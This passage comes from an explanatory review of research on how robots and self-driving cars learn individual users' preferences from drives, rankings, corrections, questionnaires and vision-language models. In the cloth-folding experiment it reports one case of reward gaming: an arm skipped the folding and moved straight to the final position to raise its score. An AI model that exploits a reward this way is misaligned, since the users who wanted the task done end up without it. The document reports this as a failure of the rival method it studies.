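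Scores for the same model vary a good deal with the test set-up. On RoboSpatial benchmark questions that ask for a point in free space, Astra scored 53 per cent in Wang and colleagues' test and 66 per cent in *GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026). In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), it scored 92 per cent on whether an object would fit somewhere but zero on giving sets of free points. Given the other two results for finding free space, the zero more likely reflects the required answer format than an inability to see free space.

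Huang and colleagues also used the measure closest to SYNAPSE's. They had ten models outline regions in 70 images, such as the cutting part of a tool, and calculated the IoU with the correct region. Gemini 4 Argon did best at 44 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 40 and Astra at 38. These scores can't be compared with SYNAPSE's 50 and 63 because the images and targets are different. They also found that a model's region could overlap the correct one even when the point it chose to act on was outside. This finding matters more here, because a car that has to stop at a particular point needs both the region and the point to be right.

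The annotators expected everyone to accept the same answer to each question, so these tests measure the factual part of finding a stopping place, not personal taste. *ParkSense* (Hu and Li, 2026) also sets the same target for every driver. It proposes that a delivery car use its idle computing time at red lights to find parking near a shop's entrance. A vision-language model would look for entrances and legal parking zones in stored satellite and street images. The paper reports that the model needs 4 to 8 seconds on the kind of hardware found in cars, and estimates that the system could earn a driver an extra $3,000 to $8,000 a year, but neither figure measures how often it picks the right spot.

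Nobody appears to have run a 2026 model on the Austin images. A useful test would run one twice, once with the learned program described in words and once with only the 29 drives and their reasons. A model that did well with the description but badly with the drives would be able to see the places but not to work out which ones this person wanted.

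## What can be learned from images and movement without any explanation?

SYNAPSE learns which features matter from the reasons people give. If a person drives a route without explaining it, the robot has to find those features in the camera images. This works quite well for preferences about ground, such as keeping off the grass, because a route shows both where the person drove and what they avoided. It works less well when several things in the images vary together, so the person usually has to provide more than a route in those cases.

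### From a path to a map of costs

Suppose Dora steers a small delivery robot from a gate to an office door. The straight line is 20 metres across an open lawn, but she takes a paved path of 26 metres. Nothing blocks the lawn, so obstacle avoidance alone can't explain the detour. It makes sense if driving on the lawn carries a higher penalty, or negative reward, than driving on the path. A cost map assigns a penalty to every small patch of ground, and the robot looks for the route with the lowest total.

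Around 2020, engineers usually made these maps by training a network to recognise a fixed list of terrains and then giving each terrain a penalty. *Visual Representation Learning for Preference-Aware Path Planning* (Sikand, Rabiee and colleagues, 2021) introduced VRL-PAP, a system that learns from ordinary driving instead of a terrain list and labelled images. It warps each camera image into a view from above, cuts it into patches about the size of the robot, and uses a small neural network to convert each patch into six numbers.

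The network learns from sets of three patches. In Dora's case, one set could be:

- the anchor, a patch of paving that she later drove over, seen from a distance
- the similar patch, which is the same piece of paving seen from closer up
- the dissimilar patch, a piece of lawn on a shorter route that the robot works out between the same two points.

For each set, the network incurs a penalty of

max(distance(anchor, similar) − distance(anchor, dissimilar) + δ, 0)

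where "distance" means the difference between two descriptions and δ is a margin. The penalty disappears once the description of the lawn is at least δ further from the anchor than the second view of the paving is. The network therefore learns to ignore the angle of view and to separate the ground Dora used from the ground she avoided.

A second network turns the six numbers into a cost, using the same patches and a similar penalty:

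max(cost(driven over) − cost(avoided) + δ, 0)

With a margin of 1, costs of 0.4 for paving and 0.9 for lawn give a penalty of 0.5. Training continues until the cost for lawn is at least 1 higher than the cost for paving.

This method ignores how far Dora was willing to go. If penalties add up by the metre, choosing 26 metres of paving over 20 metres of lawn implies that the penalty per metre is more than 1.3 times as high for lawn as for paving. An 80-metre route would have implied more than four times as high. VRL-PAP sets the same margin in both cases because it compares patches, not whole routes. It also discards any drive for which it can't find a shorter, unobstructed route. The system therefore learns nothing from someone who doesn't mind grass and drives straight across it, although the drive is good evidence of what they want.

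Sikand and colleagues tested VRL-PAP with a wheeled robot on four campus routes. The robot never left the desirable ground, and nobody had to intervene. A planner with a hand-drawn map of good paths needed up to one intervention per run on average. A system that recognised terrains from a list needed two to four, and a planner that considered only obstacles needed four to seven. The training drives were in the same area but on different routes. Elsewhere, the robot at first drove onto gravel, which it hadn't seen before. After three more demonstrations, totalling 47 seconds of driving, it avoided the gravel. It also completed a 440-metre circuit of a park without help.

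These were strong results for such small networks, but nearly everyone wants a robot to stay on the path. Nobody tested whether two people with different tastes would end up with different maps.

### Unfamiliar ground and changing tastes

VRL-PAP needs new drives when the ground looks unfamiliar. *Wait, That Feels Familiar* (Karnan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents PATERN, a system that avoids this by using the feel of the ground. PATERN starts with an operator's ranking of known terrains (concrete, then grass, then marble rocks in the main tests). A four-legged robot records how much it shakes, how its joints move and how far its feet sink. If pebble paving looks new but feels like concrete, PATERN gives it the same rank as concrete and retrains the visual networks so the robot can apply that rank from a distance.

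In an area with pebble paving, this raised the share of the robot's route that matched the operator's preferences from 94 to 100 per cent by day, and from 72 to 98 per cent at night. With about five minutes of extra data, the robot also walked a 3-mile trail with one terrain-related intervention. However, the robot has to walk on the new ground first, which may be unsafe, and it needs to have felt similar ground before.

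Karnan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know an operator's true preference without asking. Their guess is reasonable if the preference depends on how the ground feels, but people want robots to avoid flower beds for reasons other than how the beds feel to a robot. The problem is even clearer with shade. Shaded concrete was one of the new surfaces, and the correct behaviour in those tests was to treat it like any other concrete, so a car trained this way would learn to ignore the shade that Sam looks for.

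*PACER* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2024) lets the user change the ranking at any time. Its network takes an overhead view of the ground and three pairs of small terrain pictures, with the preferred terrain first in each pair. It produces a matching cost map without retraining, so it can switch from Dora's ranking to Sam's immediately. Nobody has to demonstrate anything, but the user has to know their ranking and state it.

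The first stage of training used a "realistic" order of terrains, which the first author chose with safety and good manners in mind. The second added shuffled orders, and the third added artificial ground textures. Mao and colleagues then planned routes on aerial images of places the network hadn't seen, and measured how much of each route was on the terrains the user liked best.

| Training | Realistic order | Reversed order |
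|---|---|---|
| Realistic order only | 61% | 23% |
| With shuffled orders added | 65% | 40% |
| With artificial textures added | 88% | 66% |

Training on varied preference orders helped users with unusual tastes a great deal, but their share of preferred ground was still 22 percentage points lower than that of users with ordinary tastes. Three pairs are also too few to fully rank five terrains, which takes at least four, so the network has to infer the rest from its training. On a real robot, PACER succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, but all 20 used realistic preferences. Mao and colleagues left open how easily people could use it.

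VRL-PAP's patches, one driven over and one avoided, have the same form as PACER's pairs, so in principle one short drive by Dora could supply her ranking. Combining the two methods would be worth testing.

Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CRESTE*, returned to demonstrations. They took their descriptions of the scene from large pretrained vision models, which can distinguish far more than a few drives could teach. But a rich description doesn't show which parts of it matter to the driver, so they also asked an operator to pick out bad routes. CRESTE first learns a reward from the drives alone and plans routes with it. Where a planned route departs from the person's, it generates alternatives by shifting a few points along the person's route. The operator marks the unacceptable ones, called counterfactuals, and the system retrains. It looks for a reward that makes this difference large:

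reward of the person's route − [α × reward of the rejected routes + (1 − α) × reward of the robot's own route]

When α is zero, this is ordinary learning from demonstrations. A higher α gives the rejected routes more influence. Here a person confirms that the shorter route is worse, which VRL-PAP only assumed.

Zhang and colleagues trained CRESTE on three hours of driving. They report that training on the rejected routes cut interventions by about 70 per cent in both familiar and unfamiliar places, although the robot made only two runs in each place. On an unfamiliar route of 1.9 kilometres, CRESTE needed one intervention. A planner based on PACER needed 48 and ran out of time after 1.3 kilometres. The operators intervened when a robot broke general rules, such as staying on sidewalks, so these figures don't measure anyone's personal preferences.

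| System | What the person supplies | Whose preference it learns |
|---|---|---|
| VRL-PAP | Drives | The driver's |
| PATERN | A ranking of known terrains | The operator's, extended by guesswork |
| PACER | Three ranked pairs of terrains | Any user's, without retraining |
| CRESTE | Drives and rejected routes | Mostly general rules, though one person could supply both |

All four systems come from overlapping groups at the University of Texas at Austin, and most of the robot tests took place in that city. In every case someone else chose the destination, so none of the systems learned where to stop. Their cost maps wouldn't be enough to teach them, because the middle of a road has a low driving cost but is a bad place to park. A car would need a second map, learned from the places where people stopped.

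### Shade, doors and everything else in the picture

Suppose Sam always stops in the shade near a door. His drives don't show whether he is choosing the shade or the door, just as they didn't show whether he was choosing shade or quiet. If an engineer has written the list of features, anyone can at least see which two occur together. A network that learns its own features can also use things nobody would think to list, such as dark ground, fallen leaves or a particular type of kerb.

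Some of these will match Sam's stops by coincidence. If a network can detect 1,000 unrelated properties, each present at half of all places, about 31 will be present at all of his first five stops by chance. After ten stops, about one will be left. More drives quickly rule out these coincidences, but not properties that occur together for a reason. Shade, for example, often comes from trees, which also drop leaves.

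In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (2023), Bobu, Peng and colleagues call the general problem representation misalignment. A representation is the robot's internal description of a scene or a movement, and it is misaligned when it doesn't capture what the person cares about. They argue that researchers should work on aligning representations explicitly, as well as on teaching the robot the task.

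### Teaching the features first

A robot can ask people which behaviours are alike before asking which they prefer. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a person watches three robot movements and picks the two that are most similar. In the parking example, Sam might see a shaded stop beside a red wall, a shaded stop beside a white wall, and a sunny stop beside a red wall. If he pairs the two shaded stops, the network learns to give them similar descriptions and to give less weight to the wall's colour. The penalty works like VRL-PAP's, except that a person decides which examples are similar. The robot then asks each person which movement they prefer in a series of pairs, and uses the answers to fit a reward based on the learned descriptions.

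In one simulation, each movement of a robot arm consisted of 2,037 numbers. The simulated person cared about only four features, including the arm's distance from a laptop and whether it held things upright. The network received positions and angles, not camera images. SIRL's descriptions matched these four features better than those learned without human input or those learned together with the reward.

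Bobu, Liu and colleagues also collected similarity judgements from real people and combined them into one shared description. This description helped the robot recover individual preferences, but much less than in simulation, partly because people found the movements hard to judge on the screen. Some also struggled to trade off the features, so their similarity judgements may have partly reflected their preferences.

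Sharing a description saves effort, but it assumes that people notice the same things. Dora may ignore shade and pair stops by their distance from the door. If most people answered as she does, the shared description could lose the difference between sun and shade, and more questions about Sam's preferences could not restore it.

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, applied representation alignment to camera images. Their method, RAPL, doesn't keep similarity separate from preference, because the person ranks three videos from best to worst. RAPL then adjusts a pretrained vision network so that the second-best video ends up closer to the best one than the worst video does. It uses the noisy-choice formula with distances in place of values:

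P(second is closer than worst) = e^(−d(best, second)) / (e^(−d(best, second)) + e^(−d(best, worst)))

The distance d comes from optimal transport, a method that matches the frames of one video with those of another so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. The network learns from the rankings what to look at in the videos. Once it is trained, the robot earns more reward the more closely its own video matches a demonstration the person likes.

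In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to push objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With RAPL trained on 150 ranked sets of videos, the arm succeeded in about 70 per cent of attempts, roughly the same as when it was trained on the true reward. The alternatives barely exceeded 10 per cent. Heat maps showed that one of them, ordinary reward learning from the same rankings, relied on irrelevant areas such as the background and the arm itself. RAPL still reached 45 per cent with only 25 sets. In a harder version, where colour was a distraction and the shape of the objects mattered, it reached about 65 per cent.

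The comparison with ordinary reward learning isn't quite fair, because RAPL also had ten expert demonstrations to match. But several other methods matched the same demonstrations using different visual descriptions, and they failed too, so the aligned description probably explains RAPL's success. The bigger limitation is that the video rankings came from a program that knew the true reward, and a person would be less consistent.

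Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) then tried RAPL on a real arm in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, with 20 human rankings per task. They used the learned reward to generate 200 artificial rankings, then retrained the arm on those. For each task, the user judged the arm's behaviour as good or bad in 15 different set-ups. The table gives the share judged good.

| Preference | Before retraining | RAPL, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward learning, 20 | Ordinary reward learning, 60 | 100 rankings by hand |
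|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold a fork by its handle and put it down gently | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pick up a bag of crisps by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two set-ups, so RAPL's apparent lead over hand-made rankings on the cup and the crisps means little. Its lead over ordinary learning from the same 20 rankings is much more convincing. Needing fewer rankings matters because, in these experiments, collecting 200 from people for one task took about a day. But almost everyone would want the crisps left uncrushed, so the tests show that a robot can learn from little feedback, not whether it can tell one user from another.

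If every shaded stop in the videos is also near a door, neither SIRL nor RAPL can determine whether Sam prefers the shade or the door. But the robot can choose what to show him, including combinations he never sees on his usual streets.

### Learning from videos of strangers

Recordings of people doing everyday tasks are far more plentiful than recordings of people steering robots. But a robot can't simply copy the everyday recordings, because they contain no joystick movements and a human hand doesn't move like a robot's gripper. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, instead train a model to predict how points on an object will move next. The training videos are filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, mostly in homes. When the task is opening a microwave, for example, the model predicts how points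 on the door will swing.

When the robot tries the task, it earns a reward for making the object move as predicted:

reward at each step = sum over points of max(cos(angle between predicted and actual movement), 0)

A point that moves in exactly the predicted direction scores 1, and a point that moves sideways or backwards scores 0. If the gripper misses the handle and pulls back anyway, the door doesn't move, so the robot scores 0.

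Each task started with ten demonstrations on the robot itself, followed by 100 practice attempts, which took an hour to an hour and a half. The success rate rose from 45 to 77 per cent for opening a microwave, from 45 to 73 for folding a cloth, and from 40 to 57 for wiping a counter. These are averages over three training runs, and the microwave results varied a lot between runs.

The rival method, which scores an image by how close it looks to the end of the task, finished below the starting level on all three. In one run, the arm skipped picking up the first corner of the cloth and moved straight to the position the arm would have had at the end. The score had come to depend on the arm's position rather than on whether the cloth was folded, which is the same kind of mistake as parking by fallen leaves when the rider wants shade.

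Verghese and Atkeson describe their predictor as a model of human preferences, by which they mean how objects tend to move at each step when people do the task. It learns how to open a microwave from many people's videos, but not how Dora likes hers opened. The reward formula also leaves out much of what she might care about. It measures the direction of movement but not the speed, so yanking the door and easing it open score the same at each step.

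Pooling videos from different people also causes a problem when they do things differently. The predictor minimises squared error, so if half the people fold a cloth from the left and half from the right, it will tend to predict something in between, just as averaging Dora's and Sam's drives led to place C. Training only on Sam's videos would avoid this averaging, but it would need enough footage of him, and a reward based on moving objects would still not account for shade.

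## Can other people's data or general-purpose models make up for few demonstrations?

A car can use other riders' data to learn how riders differ and then work out where a new rider fits, rather than averaging everyone together. If riders differed mostly in how far they will walk and how much they mind the sun, the car would need to estimate only two numbers for Sam, and a few drives might be enough.

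Data from other riders also give the car a better starting guess. In the earlier example, with all three places free, the car began with even odds between "door" and "shade", and a stop at A raised the probability of "door" to 86 per cent. If 80 per cent of previous riders had wanted the door, the car would begin at 80 per cent, and the same stop would raise it to 96. This starting guess works against a rider who wants shade. After a stop at B, the car would still give "door" a probability of 31 per cent, compared with 10 per cent from even odds. A second stop at B would lower it to 5 per cent. Other people's data therefore help most when the rider is typical, and an unusual rider has to supply extra evidence.

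General-purpose models use other people's data less directly, by learning from enormous collections of text and images. Such a model may already associate getting sunburned easily with wanting shade, even if no rider has told the car about the connection.

### Placing a driver by questionnaire

In *Drive My Way* (March 2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to driving style. They recruited thirty drivers, who filled in a questionnaire about their demographics, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove the same twenty scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The scenarios included overtaking, merging, turning at junctions and reacting to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

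One network turns a driver's written profile into a user embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that person's habits. Another turns a short stretch of driving (camera images, speeds and control movements) into a list of the same length. Training pulls the two lists together when they belong to the same driver and pushes them apart when they don't. For a stretch of driving by driver m, the penalty is

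−log [ e^(s(m)/τ) / sum over all drivers j of e^(s(j)/τ) ]

where s(j) is the similarity between driver j's profile and this stretch of driving, and τ controls how much small differences matter. This is a multiple-choice question about whose profile goes with the driving. Suppose Dora and Sam are the only drivers, the stretch is Dora's and τ is 0.1. If its similarity is 0.8 to her profile and 0.6 to his, the model gives her profile a probability of 88 per cent, and the penalty is 0.13. If the two similarities were equal, the penalty would be 0.69.

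To make the embedding affect how the car drives, Wang and colleagues added a component to a pretrained vision-language-action model. The model proposes a speed and a steering angle, and the component uses the embedding to make small corrections to both. They tuned the system by reinforcement learning. In each recorded situation, the model tries four actions, and each action earns more reward the closer it is to what the driver did. Actions that score above the average of the four become more likely.

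A model trained this way could still learn to ignore the embedding. To discourage that, Wang and colleagues also gave the model each driver's situations with the profile of the least similar driver. They estimated what that other driver would have done by scaling the real action by the ratio of the two drivers' averages. If Dora presses the accelerator 20 per cent of the way on average and Sam 40 per cent, then when Dora pressed it 16 per cent, the estimate for Sam should be 32 per cent. The published formula inverts the ratio, presumably because of a misprint, and would give 8 per cent. The estimate is crude because it assumes Sam always presses twice as hard as Dora, although the two might drive alike on open roads and differ only at junctions.

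### How close did the car get?

Wang and colleagues trained the system on 25 of the drivers and held back the other five. To calculate an alignment score, they clustered all the drivers by their recorded driving, had the car drive twelve test routes with one driver's profile, and counted how often the result fell into that driver's cluster. Ten evaluators also compared the car's driving with the driver's own recordings and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The baseline was a policy whose weights for speed and comfort Wang and colleagues set from each driver's driving data.

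| Driver | In the training data? | Alignment score | Baseline's score | Similarity rating | Baseline's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | yes | 0.92 | 0.42 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| D2 | yes | 0.92 | 0.58 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| D3 | no | 0.83 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| D4 | no | 0.83 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

A score of 0.92 means 11 of the 12 routes and 0.83 means 10, so the unseen drivers each did worse by only one route. Results for ten drivers ranged from 0.67 to 1.00. The scores depended a good deal on how the network processed the questionnaire. When Wang and colleagues averaged the whole profile into a single summary, these four drivers' scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.67.

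The alignment score is lenient because it only measures whether the car drives like someone in the right cluster. The car averaged 8.5 and 8.8 metres per second with the profiles of D1 and D4, and 5.6 and 6.4 with those of D2 and D3. Telling fast drivers from slow ones might be enough for a good score. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of clusters. If there were only two of equal size, guessing would score about 0.5.

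The ratings are a stricter test because they compare the car with an individual driver. But the evaluators judged only matching pairs, so the study doesn't show how highly they would have rated a mismatched pair, such as D1's recordings and a car using D4's profile. And they judged whether the driving looked similar, not whether the driver would enjoy riding in the car.

### "I'm late for work"

The car also accepts short-term instructions, such as "I'm in a hurry". For training, a language model converted each instruction into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, plus a preferred speed and a minimum time to collision. Experts reviewed the results. On a standard set of simulated routes, the car averaged 7.7 metres per second with a 67 per cent success rate under aggressive instructions, and 6.2 metres per second with a 72 per cent success rate under conservative ones. When Wang and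 colleagues kept the three weights fixed, the difference in speed almost disappeared.

An instruction can lower driving performance when it reinforces a driver's habits. D1's profile already made the car fast. In the emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction raised its average speed from 8.1 to 9.6 metres per second and lowered its driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, from 95.10 to 84.02. The other three drivers' scores fell by less than 2 points. The test used only three routes of each type, and each route ended at the first collision, so a single crash could explain most of D1's drop.

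### The risk of stereotyping

For a driver outside the training data, the questionnaire is the car's only source of information about personal style, so the driver doesn't have to demonstrate anything. But two people who give the same answers get the same embedding, and the car will drive identically for both. If the older commuters among the 25 training drivers happened to drive slowly, the car would also drive slowly for a new older commuter who likes to drive fast.

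Twenty-five people are also too few to separate the effects of age, experience and reasons for driving. The training penalty encourages the network to use any detail that helps tell the drivers apart, including details unrelated to driving. Wang and colleagues didn't test the system without the demographic answers, so it isn't clear how much it depends on them. The scores for D3 and D4 suggest that the profiles contain some useful information, but they don't show how well the system works for people whose driving doesn't match their profile, whom the profiles could disadvantage most.

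Removing the demographic questions would help, but other answers can still hint at the same information. For instance, someone who drives mainly to school and back is probably a parent. A wrong embedding is also hard to notice and correct because it is a list of numbers, whereas a rider can read "distance to door ≤ 10" in a SYNAPSE program and object to it.

A better solution would be to treat the profile as a starting guess and let the driver's behaviour override it, as Sam's two stops at B did in the example. Drive My Way already has a network that turns driving into an embedding comparable with the profile's. Wang and colleagues used that network only during training, but a car could in principle use it to update the driver's embedding after a few trips.

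### Recognising a preference in someone else's demonstration

Existing demonstrations of household tasks often show people doing the same thing in different ways, without labels for the differences. For example, some people might pick up a cup near the rim and others near the base, but every recording has the same instruction. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a way for the robot to add the missing labels itself.

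Hong and colleagues first train a single model on tasks whose demonstrations have labels such as "grasp low". The model learns to follow an instruction that ends in "Preference: grasp low", and to watch a short clip and answer whether the robot grasped the object low or high. When a new task comes with unlabelled demonstrations, the researchers use a frozen copy of the model to label them, then train the policy on the new demonstrations and their labels.

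The labels matter because ordinary training on a new task can erase the robot's ability to follow preferences. Before training on the new tasks, the policy followed requests about where to place an object 80 per cent of the time and requests about grasp height 88 per cent of the time, though it often failed at the task itself. After training on the new demonstrations without labels, it was better at grasping but followed those requests only 52 and 50 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had ignored them. With the robot's own labels, the figures were 83 and 90 per cent. They fell to 50 and 55 per cent when the labels were shuffled, so the benefit depended on the labels being correct.

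The table gives the simulation results for all five preferences. The comparison system also trained on labelled demonstrations of earlier tasks, but it never learned to recognise preferences and had no labels for the new task.

| Preference | Clips labelled correctly | Requests followed, comparison system | Requests followed, robot's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp low or high | 100% | 59% | 90% |
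| Release low or high | 100% | 53% | 81% |
| Pass near or far from an obstacle | 92% | 57% | 75% |
| Grasp from the side or the top | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Place in the centre or a corner | 90% | 67% | 83% |
| Average | 96.4% | 59.4% | 83.8% |

Hong and colleagues give the last average as 84.8 per cent in their abstract and 83.8 in the rest of the paper. The five figures average 83.8, so the abstract is wrong. The robot still failed to follow almost a fifth of the requests about release height, even though the labels for that preference were perfect, so labelling isn't the only difficulty.

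Hong and colleagues transferred preferences between quite different tasks on a real robot arm. The robot learned how widely to go around an obstacle while carrying objects, then applied that preference to pushing a bowl. It also learned in air hockey whether to aim directly or bounce the shot off the side, and applied that to billiards. It followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, while the comparison system did so in 21.

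Labelling by hand compares better with the automatic method than these figures suggest. With only ten correctly labelled demonstrations of the new task, the simulated robot followed 75 per cent of requests about placement and 86 per cent about grasp height. A person could label ten clips in a few minutes, so the automatic method is most useful for a robot that must learn many tasks.

The method's vocabulary is fixed, and the recogniser has no "neither" label. Suppose a car had learned only to distinguish stops close to the door from stops far away. It would label Sam's stop at B "far". If it acted on this label, it would take him far from the door whether or not he would be in the shade. The new demonstrations must also include the behaviour the user will ask for.

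Hong and colleagues' users state their preference, so the robot never has to infer it. But the recogniser could probably help with inferring preferences too. If it were given several clips of Dora setting down cups and labelled nearly all of them "corner", the robot could start using corners without being told. The recogniser would have learned to recognise that habit entirely from other people's demonstrations.

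### Using words to interpret a correction

A general-purpose language model can help a robot interpret what one person does, even without data from other users of the same robot. In the earlier parking example, the car wrongly inferred from being moved from C to B that the rider liked both shade and walking, and it needed a second correction to separate the two preferences. A few words with the first correction could have prevented the mistake.

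Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use words in this way. The person corrects the robot's movement and says something at the same time, such as "Stay far from the cones!" A language model first decides which features the remark is about. It then suggests how much the weight on each of those features should change and how confident it is. The robot combines this with the physical correction, one feature at a time:

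change in weight = (σ² × change in the feature + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

μ is the change that the language model suggests, σ² is larger when the model's uncertainty is higher, and Λ is large for features the person didn't mention, which keeps their weights almost fixed. The result is close to μ when σ² is very small, and close to the physical correction divided by Λ when σ² is very large.

Suppose the rider who moves the car from C to B also says "I'd rather be in the shade". The move raises both features by 1, with distance measured in tens of metres. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the formula treats the two features.

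| Feature | Λ | σ² | μ | Change in weight | Change from the correction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Distance | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

The car has now learned that the rider likes shade but almost nothing about walking, which is right because the correction was ambiguous on that point.

Abi Nader and colleagues knew the true weights in simulation, so they could measure the error in the learned ones. In a driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with physical corrections alone and 0.08 with QuickLAP. With a robot arm, the error fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The abstract reports a reduction of over 70 per cent, which fits the driving scene but not the arm, where the reduction was 56 per cent.

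A version that used only the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full method in these simulations. The language model's input still included what the physical correction had changed, and the simulated person's remarks corresponded closely to the robot's features. A pilot study with 12 expert users and a real robot arm produced similar results.

Fifteen non-experts then used a steering wheel and their voice to teach a simulated car, and here QuickLAP did significantly better than either words or corrections alone. People often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any one feature. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. The participants ranked QuickLAP above both alternatives and found it easier to understand than corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use.

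None of this shows that QuickLAP can learn a personal preference. As in Bıyık and colleagues' study, the experimenters chose the goal. They showed participants the behaviour they wanted the car to learn, which let them measure the error. The engineers also chose the features in advance, so even a perfect language model couldn't act on "it's too noisy here" if the car had no feature for noise.

### What does "a bit more" mean?

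Robledo and colleagues use a language model to choose from a range of styles the robot has already learned. A network assigns each demonstration a single number, and training keeps the gap between any two numbers proportional to the difference between the movements. People have to label only the two extremes, such as the gentlest and firmest ways to wipe a table. When a user asks for "a bit more pressure", the language model picks a new number between those of the two extremes.

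With labels for only the two extremes, this method worked about as well as an ordinary language-conditioned policy with labels for every style in the data, and much better than an ordinary policy with the same two labels. In a cloth-folding task, it gradually folded more loosely as the request to do so was repeated, while the ordinary policy soon stopped responding. The requests came from another language model, not from real users, and each task had only one scale.

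The instructions to the language model also define "slightly more" as a move of about 10 to 20 per cent of the range, although its meaning ought to depend on the person. If a car's range ran from 5 to 45 metres from the door, "slightly closer" would mean about 4 to 8 metres for everybody. Dora may have meant two metres. She can ask again, but the car will use the same step next time unless it also learns what she means by "slightly".

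### The jobs people hand over

A person's daily routine can reveal their preferences without demonstrations made for the robot. *PARAssist* compares the tasks a person does alone with the ones they ask a robot to do. A vision-language model rates every task on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down and lifting. A simple statistical model then learns which demands are associated with requests for help. Because the ratings put different tasks on the same scales, a few examples can be enough. For example, a person who asks for help with high shelves may also want help with anything else out of reach.

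In the tests, three simulated user histories all ended with the same vague request, "help me with the laundry". The robot most often suggested moving a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer for the user who avoided reaching up, picking up a sock from the floor for the user who avoided bending, and fetching the detergent for the user who avoided heavy lifting. At least one of its top two suggestions suited the user's history in 29 of 30 trials. Without the personal part of the scoring, neither of the top two suggestions involved the right kind of help in 7 of the 10 reaching trials and 6 of the 10 lifting trials.

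The patterns were scripted, and no real users judged the suggestions. In real life, people also do hard jobs themselves because they enjoy them or don't trust a robot with them, so the pattern could mislead the robot. Generating suggestions took around a minute on average, which is a long wait for help with a small task.

### From sorting rules to watching a video

Researchers were already using general-purpose models to infer household preferences in 2023. In TidyBot, as *PARAssist* summarises it, a language model inferred a robot's general sorting rules from examples of where a user wanted things to go. The examples were text, so the robot didn't have to work out from images what the user had done.

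In *Visual Preference Inference*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to infer preferences from images alone. They gave GPT-4V a series of images in which objects on a table moved one at a time. The model first described what had changed between consecutive images, then chose the most likely preference from a list of nine, such as grouping objects by colour or lining them up. With simulated blocks, it identified vertical arrangements 90 per cent of the time and horizontal ones 80 per cent. For arrangements in one part of the table, it scored 65 per cent, compared with 85 per cent without the intermediate descriptions. Choosing from a list made the task easier, as it does for Hong and colleagues' recogniser.

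A language model may guess when it has no evidence of what a person wants. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested asked too few questions about how simulated users wanted their breakfast, and didn't always follow the answers. Training a model to ask useful questions improved how well it satisfied new users' preferences by 6.1 per cent over the best untrained alternative. The gain is modest, and the kitchen was simulated only in text. But failing to ask has the same effect as a questionnaire that puts someone in the wrong group, because the user gets what the model predicts people usually want.

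Current models can also control a robot directly. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a single video of a person doing a task could guide GPT-6 Astra without retraining. Software selected key frames from the video and gave them to Astra with the instruction and live camera images. Astra chose each movement, and a separate controller checked and carried it out.

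| Task | Successes without video | Successes with video | Average time without video | Average time with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red towel | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 24.6 min | 18.9 min |
| Pick up a notebook | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 24.6 min | 16.1 min |

The video probably helped. If it made no difference, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that all four successes in the twelve attempts came from those with the video. But twelve attempts are very few, and the results could be quite different with other objects.

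They also concern a different problem from Sam's. Without the video the robot couldn't pick up the towel at all, so the video showed it how to do the task, not which of several successful ways the person preferred. To test for a preference, Dora and Sam could each record a video of picking up the towel in their own way, and the robot would have to handle a new object in the style of whichever person it was serving.

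Another of Cheng and colleagues' tests came closer to that. They gave Astra a picture of arranged fruit, and it reproduced the arrangement in all three attempts. Another person could have got a different arrangement by supplying a different picture. But the picture showed exactly where each fruit should go. To place a pear that wasn't in the picture, the robot would have to work out why the person had arranged the other fruit that way.

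## Do people want a car to do what they would do themselves?

Most methods of learning from demonstrations assume that what people do shows what they want a robot to do. For example, *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people who use self-driving cars want a driving style close to their own habits. The noisy-choice model allows for mistakes, but it still treats a driver's choices as a guide to what the car should do.

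But even if a car has learned exactly what Dora values when she drives, she may value different things as a passenger. Researchers can test this for driving style by recording someone's driving, playing it back with the same person as the passenger, and asking how they liked the ride.

### Riding in a copy of your own driving

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this with 15 students in a simple simulator with a projection screen, steering wheel and pedals. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route. In a later session they were passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The students didn't know one style was theirs. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded steering, because some people in a pilot had recognised their own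 driving from its quirks. They scored how defensive each style was, using features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

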